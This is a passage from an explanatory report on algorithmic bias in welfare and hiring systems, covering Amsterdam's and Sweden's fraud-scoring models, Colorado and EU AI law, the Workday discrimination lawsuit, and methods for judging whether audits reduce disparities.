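The label is another possible cause. "Wrongly flagged" means a reviewer found nothing worth investigating, and the city admitted this judgement was subjective. If reviewers found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, fewer of them would count as wrongly flagged, and the screening would appear biased against Dutch people. The same doubt applies to the figures for caseworkers.

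Accounts also differ on how directly the pilot compared the model with people. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had to rely on earlier figures for the comparison.

### Why the city stopped, and what critics make of it

The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the project in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with such bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

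De Koning had described the approach as a scientific trial of whether the system would work. On that view the safeguards succeeded, because the city set its criteria in advance, measured the results and withdrew the system before it could affect many more people. The city also disclosed several versions of the model to journalists and tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do.

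De Zwart draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Amsterdam used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still pursued a fundamentally bad idea, because governments cannot legitimately use past data to judge what a particular citizen will do. That objection would apply even if the pilot had found no disparity. Kersing (2026) argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Digital Welfare State*, that claims of objectivity conceal the political choices in such systems. Amsterdam made such choices when it decided to equalise the false positive share, and to do so by nationality but not by sex or parenthood.

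The pilot showed that passing a bias test on stored cases was a poor guide to results about a year later. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding problems, which weakened the practical argument for trying again. The pilot tested only one model, one correction and one threshold, so it does not prove that fair scoring is impossible.

Unequal treatment continued after the pilot ended. Applications went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this return to caseworkers a decision in its own right, and the ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias but had postponed it several times by 2025. A model makes the same mistake on every application, while caseworkers'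 mistakes vary, so the model's bias is easier to measure but harder for an applicant to escape.

An independent commission that studied Rotterdam's model would allow profiling under strict conditions, alongside random checks that can reveal what the profile misses (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). It rejected inputs such as sex, postcode, low literacy and professional appearance, and considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people it selected. It accepted age, although Amsterdam had removed it at the recipients' request and it had distorted Rotterdam's scores. The commission would also permit more profiling if the aim were to help people correct their paperwork rather than catch them out. De Zwart similarly suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

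Procedural safeguards may not persuade benefit recipients to accept AI decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised recipients' trust in such decisions and did not change their basic opposition.

### Sweden withdraws a similar model

In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* revealed that Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, had been secretly scoring hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients for fraud. The system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024).

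The link between the investigation and the official response is unusually well documented. In June 2025 Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry into checks on a benefit for parents who miss work to care for a child. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one reason for the inquiry. Försäkringskassan replied that September and stopped using the model, as Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports. IMY closed the case with its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

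In a 2026 report to the government, Försäkringskassan wrote that it was still developing and evaluating risk-based selection profiles to make its checks more accurate. It does not appear to have published any test of whether these profiles flag the same groups.

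## Legal duties not to discriminate: Colorado, the European Union and the Workday lawsuit

Sweden's data-protection authority questioned the welfare agency under general privacy law. Colorado and the European Union have written laws specifically for AI systems that help make important decisions about people. Job applicants are suing the software company Workday in a federal court in California under decades-old discrimination laws.

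| Approach | Example | When it applies | Who has to look for a disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Colorado's 2024 Act, now repealed | Before and during use | The system's developer and the organisations that use it |
| Technical requirements before sale | The EU's AI Act | Mainly before sale | The company that sells the system |
| Liability afterwards | The lawsuit against Workday | After someone complains of harm | The people who sue |

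### Colorado's duty of care

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. The law required developers, who make or sell such systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment.

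Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. Following the risk framework published by NIST, the US standards institute, would have helped a deployer show reasonable care, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

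New York City's audit law lets an employer publish a bad result and keep using the tool, but Colorado's Act would have required a response. The Act set no maximum disparity, so the attorney general and the courts would have had to decide how much care was reasonable.

None of these duties ever took effect. They were due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to June, and Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May, before they could start. Nobody can know whether they would have reduced any disparity. Some companies may have tested their systems in preparation, but no one appears to have measured that.

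### What Colorado requires from 2027

The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that uses personal data to score, rank or otherwise assess people, if the output materially influences a decision about work, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. Under the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* describes it, an employer that uses such a tool must

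- tell applicants beforehand,
- explain a rejection, and the tool's part in it, within 30 days,
- let applicants correct wrong personal data, and
- offer human review if that is commercially reasonable.

The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the software. This requirement is sensible because people in the University of Washington experiment readily followed biased recommendations. But a reviewer looking at one application can correct a wrong employment date without learning that the tool recommends, say, 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The law does not require anyone to calculate those rates. Developers must tell customers only about the risks they know of, so a developer that has never tested for disparities may have little to report.

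The two law firms disagree about the law's reach. Davis Wright Tremaine calls it significantly narrower than the 2024 Act. Goodwin notes that it removes exemptions for banks and may cover tools with less influence over a decision, because the output only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it. Colorado's test would probably cover a résumé score that New York City exempts because other criteria count for slightly more. The new law covers some organisations and tools that the old one did not, but requires much less of them. Many health-care organisations and insurers remain largely exempt.

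### The dispute over the repeal

When Polis signed the 2024 Act, he warned that it created a "complex compliance regime". Businesses also objected to its complexity and cost. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the new law removed the duty of care and many important testing requirements. EPIC also objects that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts.

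Goodwin expects many companies to test their systems anyway, because the law requires courts hearing lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination statutes to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to fault. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the software vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%, the vendor owes $70,000. Any contract clause that requires the employer to reimburse the vendor is void.

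A vendor in that position has reason to check a tool for disparities before selling it, and to describe the tool's intended uses narrowly, since developers are generally not liable when customers go beyond them. The applicant also bears a new risk, because if the vendor cannot pay its $70,000, the applicant cannot collect that share from the employer.

The law also faces a possible court challenge. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the 2024 Act, claiming that it violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department asked to join the case. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act or its replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. EPIC thinks the Act's repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot. As of May 2026, xAI had until 11 June to file a new request for an injunction,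 and Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a ruling in xAI's favour could delay the replacement law.

### The EU's requirements before sale

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI much as older laws regulate lifts or medical devices. It classes many systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers, assess benefit claims or identify people by their faces as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the provider must meet technical requirements, several of which concern bias:

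- Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people and places for which the system is intended.
- Article 13 requires instructions that, where appropriate, tell customers how well the system performs for particular groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and helps them avoid relying on it too much.
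- Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later training.

The rule on representative data addresses the likely mismatch between pymetrics's test players and its real applicants. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. This matters because Amsterdam's welfare model appeared to treat nationalities almost equally on stored cases but not in its live pilot.

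Unlike Meta's housing-ads settlement, the Act does not limit the size of a disparity. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Regulators can ask for the technical documentation, but providers do not have to publish the results of their bias tests.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Goodwin notes that EU institutions reached a political agreement in May to delay them, and the institutions gave final approval in June. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring, credit and welfare systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the deadline is generally exempt until its provider significantly changes its design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

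There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the bias duties work. The Act's bans on a few practices, such as using biometric data to infer someone's race, have applied since February 2025, but they don't cover bias in the systems the Act permits. Companies may already be checking their data to prepare for the other rules, but any evidence of that would come mainly from their own records.

In 2025 the European Commission also withdrew a proposed directive that would have made lawsuits easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Access to that kind of evidence has become a central dispute in the Workday case.

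### Why a software vendor might be liable

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

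Workday argued that it only supplied software and that the statutes did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. That July, she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

She started from the federal employment-discrimination statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of that employer. Other courts had held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer hands it a job that employers traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a job. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some people and rejected others, instead of mechanically applying criteria the employer had set. If that is true, Workday was doing part of the hiring. The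 theory would probably not cover software that only removes applicants who lack a licence the employer requires.

Lin illustrated the need for this rule with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who don't know what the tool does have no intent to discriminate, so if the vendor were also exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But she found that Mobley had not adequately claimed that Workday itself discriminated on purpose. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found workers for employers.

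The ruling did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. It established only that Mobley could win if he proves what he alleges.

### From one applicant to a possible class action

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had objected to the group's potential size, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". More than 15,000 people have since joined. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed by HiredScore tools, which Workday had acquired the year before.

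In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination statute. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought this changed little, because courts and the EEOC had accepted such claims for years (Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). However, two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that only existing employees can bring such claims under the statute. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. The age claims could therefore reach a judgment and then fail on appeal.

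On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that applicants outside California could sue under that state's discrimination law, because they allege that Workday took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software can detect illness through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Her decision is little evidence that the software does so. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Workday had objected only to the late addition of the claim, not its substance. Lin dismissed on procedural grounds a claim of bias against Asian American applicants.

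In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed tools, that each customer chooses whether and how to use them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the people who joined the collective. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

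### What the court records could reveal

The lawsuit has not yet produced a public measurement of how Workday's tools treat different groups. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on three kinds of records the plaintiffs wanted.

| Records | What they could show | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's own bias tests | Whether the company had found a disparity | Workday can keep them confidential |
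| Employers' data on applicants | Selection rates for each group and job | Workday does not have to produce them |
| Workday's federal filings about its own workforce | The race and sex of its employees | Workday must produce them |

Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she reasoned that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and that the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing and showing some HiredScore data to an outside auditor. Lin upheld the ruling in June.

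Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. If it used the results to defend itself in court, it might have to disclose the data behind them, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers. The company can therefore wait to see whether disclosure would help its case.

The applicants' data would be the most useful evidence, because it would allow a job-by-job analysis like the one Bommasani and colleagues did at pymetrics. But Workday's customers own the data under their contracts, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead. Some of the organisations the plaintiffs approached told them to ask Workday.

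The workforce filings are a poor substitute because they mostly cover employees, and selection rates also depend on who applied. If 5% of the people a company hires are Black, the selection rates are equal when 5% of its applicants were Black, but the impact ratio is about 0.3 when 15% were. Workday's filings as a federal contractor may be more useful, since contractors had to analyse their applicants as well as their employees.

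According to Workday, even the data the plaintiffs have obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The plaintiffs might be able to estimate ages from the graduation dates on résumés, but some applicants leave those out, perhaps to avoid age discrimination.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report being rejected or ignored by nearly 500 employers that did not use a disputed tool, as well as by the 112 that did. This is weak evidence in its favour, because people join such a lawsuit only after a rejection, and most applications are rejected anyway. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. To measure a disparity, the plaintiffs need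 records of everyone who applied for a job, including those who got it.

### The federal retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), it cited its own guidance on AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement as far as the law allowed, and several have done so:

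- The EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, and now plans to rescind the Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.
- The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for federally funded programmes in December 2025. The health department ended liability under its own version in July 2026.
- The Labor Department lost its authority to police federal contractors' hiring by race and sex in January 2025, when Trump revoked the order behind it.
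- The housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact rules in January 2026.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to stop applying the doctrine to lending.

Private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue, but they are a weaker tool. The EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its hiring records, while Mobley's lawyers have spent much of 2026 arguing over who holds the records in his case.

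The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation, which Polis supported, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI models to produce false results.

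That could happen if a developer altered an accurate score only to equalise selection rates, but it is not true of every correction. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of spending, it selected more Black patients and was better at finding sick people. In Goodwin's view, federal pressure had not slowed state lawmaking by May 2026.

### California and Illinois

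California and Illinois have applied their existing discrimination laws to AI. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make clear that an employer can be liable for discrimination by automated tools. A court may consider whether the employer tested a tool for bias and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep the tools' data for at least four years, which could help with evidence problems like Mobley's. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to tell applicants about automated decisions and, in some cases, let them opt out.

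Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. It also bans them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. Neither Colorado nor Illinois requires employers to publish a bias audit or sets a maximum disparity.

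### Does liability change what companies do?

No published study appears to have measured whether the threat of lawsuits leads vendors to build fairer tools or employers to use them differently. The nearest evidence is law firms' advice to their clients. CDF Labor Law advises employers to test regularly for disparate impact, keep the records and negotiate access to the vendor's data. Houston Harbaugh recommends that lawyers select the data and design the tests from the start if a company wants to keep the results privileged.

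Companies that follow both pieces of advice may find and fix more disparities, but outsiders would have no way to check. Lawsuits can deter discrimination only if people know they have grounds to sue. Claims Journal notes that there has been little litigation over AI hiring tools, possibly because many applicants don't know when employers use them. The notices that Illinois now requires, and that Colorado will require from January, could lead to more lawsuits by making applicants aware of these tools.

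## How to tell whether an audit or a law caused an improvement

An audit or a legal threat made a system fairer only if the system would have stayed less fair without it. A smaller disparity afterwards is weak evidence of that, because disparities can shrink for other reasons.

### Why a disparity can shrink on its own

Face and speech recognition have become more accurate across whole industries, so a company that ignores an audit may still report a smaller gap after its next software update. Customers may not know the software has changed. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gave language models the same investment task in September 2025 and September 2026. The models decided how much to invest in a start-up based on a pitch in which the founder's name and university varied. Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities.

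A year later, only one of the first four models was still available under the same name. Its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth on identical prompts. If someone had published an audit of that model in the meantime, the drop would have looked like a response to the audit. University is not a protected trait, but a racial or gender gap could change in the same way. New York lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year, which is longer than any notice period for model changes that Facchini found in AI providers' documents.

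The people or material in the test can change too. If a speech recogniser works so badly for some speakers of a dialect that they stop using it, the average error rate for the remaining speakers falls. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of the app's recommendations can produce different results when they start only a few days apart, because different videos have become popular. Unless the auditors publish the videos they received, nobody can tell later whether the content or the algorithm changed.

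Auditors also tend to pick the systems that look worst, and some of those look bad partly by chance. Suppose 100 hiring tools all have a true gap of 10 points, but small samples make the measured gap vary between 4 and 16. An auditor who names the ten worst will publish gaps of about 15 points. If the auditor retests those tools on new applicants, the gaps will average about 10 points because of regression to the mean, even if no vendor has changed anything.

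Finally, a vendor may fix only what the auditor measures, as Raji and colleagues suspected of the face-analysis companies. The disparity can also move to another stage of the process. Facchini cites research on ride-hailing platforms that changed what drivers could see before accepting a request. The discrimination that earlier studies had found at the request stage disappeared, but drivers instead discriminated by cancelling rides after accepting them.

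### When the gap halves but the ratio stays the same

Even a real improvement can look like none, depending on the measure. In this example, a system's error rate halves for both groups.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group A | 20% | 10% |
| Error rate, group B | 5% | 2.5% |
| Absolute gap | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 4 | 4 |
| Ratio of correct results (A ÷ B) | 0.84 | 0.92 |

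The company can truthfully say it halved the gap, even though group A still has four times as many errors as the other group. The last row, calculated like an impact ratio, shows a modest improvement.

The absolute gap and the ratio can even move in opposite directions. In the earlier example of two face-matching systems, the newer one had a smaller gap but a much higher ratio. The gap is usually better for estimating how many people a change has spared, and the ratio for showing how unevenly the remaining errors fall. When the two move in opposite directions, an auditor who chooses between them after seeing the results can conclude either that bias fell or that it rose, so it is safer to name the main measure in advance and report both.

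### Comparing an audited firm with an unaudited one

A before-and-after comparison is the weakest design because it can't separate the audit's effect from the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. Also measuring an unaudited firm over that period gives an estimate of what would have happened without the audit.

| | Gap before | Gap after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited firm | 20 points | 5 points | 15 points |
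| Unaudited firm | 20 points | 12 points | 8 points |

effect of the audit = (20 − 5) − (20 − 12) = 7 points

This method is called difference-in-differences. Looking at the audited firm alone would have credited the audit with 15 points, more than twice as much.

The calculation assumes that, without the audit, the audited firm's gap would also have fallen by 8 points. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, but researchers can check whether the two firms' gaps moved together in earlier years. Researchers could not use this method in the face-analysis retest because nobody had measured the comparison companies before the audit.

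If the unaudited firm read about its rival's audit and fixed its own product, part of its 8-point fall was due to the audit, and the 7-point estimate is too low. If the auditor chose the first firm because of an unusually bad result, regression to the mean makes the estimate too high. With only two firms, one unrelated product update could account for the whole 7 points, so a convincing study needs many audited and many unaudited firms.

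The choice between gaps and ratios matters here too. Suppose an audited firm's gap falls from 30 points to 15 and an unaudited firm's falls from 10 to 5. The audited firm's gap fell by 10 points more, so the audit appears to have helped. But both firms halved their gaps, so the audit appears to have had no effect if the changes are compared in proportion.

### Switches, staggered dates and lotteries

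Running the same system with a correction on and off, at the same time and for similar people, removes most of these problems. The paired-ad test of Meta's housing correction did this, so a general improvement in Meta's technology could not explain the difference. This design measures what the correction does, but not whether a law or an audit led the company to adopt it. In Meta's case that was easy to tell, because the settlement required the correction.

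Researchers can measure a law's effect by comparing places that adopt similar laws at different times. Suppose one state requires bias audits from 2027, a second from 2029 and a third from 2031. If disparities fall in each state soon after its own law begins, an industry-wide improvement is an unlikely explanation, because it would have reached all three at once. Canadian provinces, for example, introduced rules on publishing high public-sector salaries at different times. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) cites research on Canadian universities which found that disclosure narrowed the gender pay gap by slowing the growth of men's pay.

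Comparing states that adopt a law at different times works less well when vendors sell the same software everywhere. If a vendor fixes its hiring tool to satisfy the first state's law, employers in the other states get the same fix, and the law appears to have had no effect. States that legislate early may also differ from the rest in ways that affect hiring.

Random assignment is the strongest design. A regulator that can inspect only 200 of 400 employers could choose the 200 by lottery and compare their hiring disparities with those of the other 200 a year later. The two groups would differ at first only by chance, so a large difference afterwards would almost certainly come from the inspections. The regulator would also need hiring records from the employers it did not inspect, and should collect them at the end, since an earlier request might prompt employers to test their tools. New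 York's enforcement department could run such a lottery, but no one appears to have run one for AI bias audits.

### How often audits lead to action

Researchers have reviewed many AI audits, but none of these reviews gives a reliable rate of success. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) covered the kinds of problems earlier audits had found, but not what happened afterward. Birhane and colleagues looked for consequences and found that those of academic audits were often unclear, at least at the time of publication. Among academic studies of particular products, models or algorithms, about a third mentioned "bias" in the abstract and only 14% mentioned "accountability". Few came with demands for a specific change.

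Audits by journalists had the most impact in the review. One investigation led to the end of a liver-transplant algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients. But the reviewers studied two of the most prominent news organisations, whose record is probably better than average. They also counted effects as modest as press coverage.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms built mainly from news reports, suggests that companies seldom respond in public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 of these harms and found that only 48 had a recorded response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. Since the editors began looking for responses in 2023, 5.8% of new incidents have had one. These responses may only acknowledge the problem. The database covers reported harms rather than audits, and its editors have probably missed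 some replies.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures, lists the 2020 finding on speech recognition as a risk that the five companies disclosed neither before nor after it was reported, but they may still have improved their products. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that when an internal audit catches a problem before release, the company can fix it without the public knowing. The public record therefore misses some of the most successful audits, along with those that companies ignored.

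The reviews are more useful on the conditions that tend to accompany action:

- **Publicity and a named target.** Birhane and colleagues found the most visible changes after audits that named a company and attracted the press, activists or regulators. Twitter stopped automatically cropping most image previews after users showed that the software often favoured white faces over Black ones, according to *Can AI be Auditable?*
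- **Access.** The Dutch agency that pays student grants gave outside auditors data and documents on the software it used to select students for checks. The auditors found discrimination, and the affected students obtained redress. *Access Denied* (2025) describes two other collaborations in which access let researchers correct a model as well as diagnose it.
- **Someone with legal power.** HireVue, the video-interview company, paid for an audit of its assessments. Birhane and colleagues note that it announced an end to facial analysis only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. In Idaho, a court order stopped an algorithm from cutting benefits for people with developmental disabilities.

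These conditions may not cause companies to act. Journalists and lawyers choose cases they expect to win, and a flagrant disparity attracts both publicity and a quick correction. Repeat testing has the least evidence of these conditions because few auditors have done it. It probably adds pressure, since a company that expects a retest has more to lose by doing nothing, and it is the only way to learn whether the correction worked.

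### What pay-gap reporting achieved in the UK

Economists have studied a similar disclosure rule outside AI with much better data. Since 2018, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff have had to publish every year the gap between men's and women's average hourly pay. The regulator can seek unlimited fines for employers that don't publish, but not for those whose gap stays the same or grows. About 10,500 firms must report, and by 2020 the authorities considered all of them to have complied.

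Firms just below the size limit provide a comparison group. According to an article on LSE Blogs, a firm with 249 employees is probably much like one with 251, but only the larger firm has to report. Blundell and colleagues used pay data from 2013 to 2021 to compare workers at firms up to 50 employees above or below the limit. They classified firms by their size in 2015, before the government had announced the limit, because some firms might later have stayed small to avoid reporting. They then calculated how much women's pay had changed relative to men's at firms that had to report, and subtracted the corresponding change at firms that did not.

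The rule narrowed the gap between men's and women's hourly pay by about 3 percentage points. The gap had been 16% of men's pay, so this closed about 19% of it. Men's pay grew 2.9% less than it would have without the rule, through smaller bonuses and fewer promotions, while women's pay did not rise significantly. This is levelling down, as when Meta's housing correction reduced an ad's reach in both groups.

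Several checks support the finding. Pay had moved in parallel in the two groups of firms before the rule, and the researchers found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis with invented size limits. The estimated effect also dipped in 2020, when the government suspended reporting during the pandemic, although that year's figures are less precise. However, the effect on the pay gap loses statistical significance under some other reasonable choices, such as including firms within 100 employees of the limit. It also becomes smaller and insignificant when the analysis includes people who joined or left firms, not only those who stayed.

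Taken alone, the pay gap figures that UK firms publish show little improvement. The average reported gap in median pay was 12% in the first year and stayed between 12% and 13% afterwards. *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a comparison of the first two years that found an improvement of 0.41 points, and only among firms with 250 to 499 employees. These figures include much larger firms and new recruits, and have no unaffected firms for comparison. If the gap would otherwise have grown, they could stay flat even if the rule worked.

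Public pressure may explain part of the effect. Firms that spent more on advertising, and so had more reason to protect their image, seemed to narrow their pay gaps more, but the difference was not statistically significant. An Austrian law that required firms to disclose pay only internally had no measurable effect on the gap, while a similar Danish law narrowed it.

The British result makes it plausible that publication alone can reduce a disparity in hiring software, but conditions in New York are less favourable. British firms above a certain headcount must report the same set of figures on a central government website, whereas New York employers decide much of this themselves. Employers can also change what they pay on their own, but they usually need a vendor to change a hiring tool. If a future audit law applied only to employers above a certain size, researchers could at least evaluate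 it in the same way as the British rule.

### Leverage or a show of compliance

People who think audits can pressure companies to improve their systems cite the changes that followed public audits. Raji and Buolamwini, for example, point to the new versions that all three companies released after the face-analysis audit. Groves concludes that New York's law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer, but still credits it with establishing a standard test.

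Sceptics think audits often protect the system instead of the people it judges. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an ICLR blog post, argues that a client can steer its auditor towards a fairness measure its system will pass, then use the report to deflect lawsuits and further scrutiny. It adds that COMPAS stayed in use while researchers argued over which measure was right. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system.

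Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) add in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit can approve a system built for the wrong purpose, such as the health-care score that predicted spending instead of illness. They want auditors to ask who chose the system's objective, who bears its errors and who can challenge it. These questions could have exposed the problem with the health-care score, but they don't produce a measurement that someone can repeat a year later.

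The sceptics' case is strongest for audits that the company pays for and controls, and that carry no consequences for a bad result. Most of the successes on the other side come from outsiders who named a target and kept up the pressure. Both sides rely largely on chosen examples. The pay-gap study partly supports each view. British employers faced no penalty for a large gap, yet those near the size limit seem to have narrowed theirs, which is more than a show of compliance would have achieved. But the women the rule was meant to help were, on average, paid no more than before.
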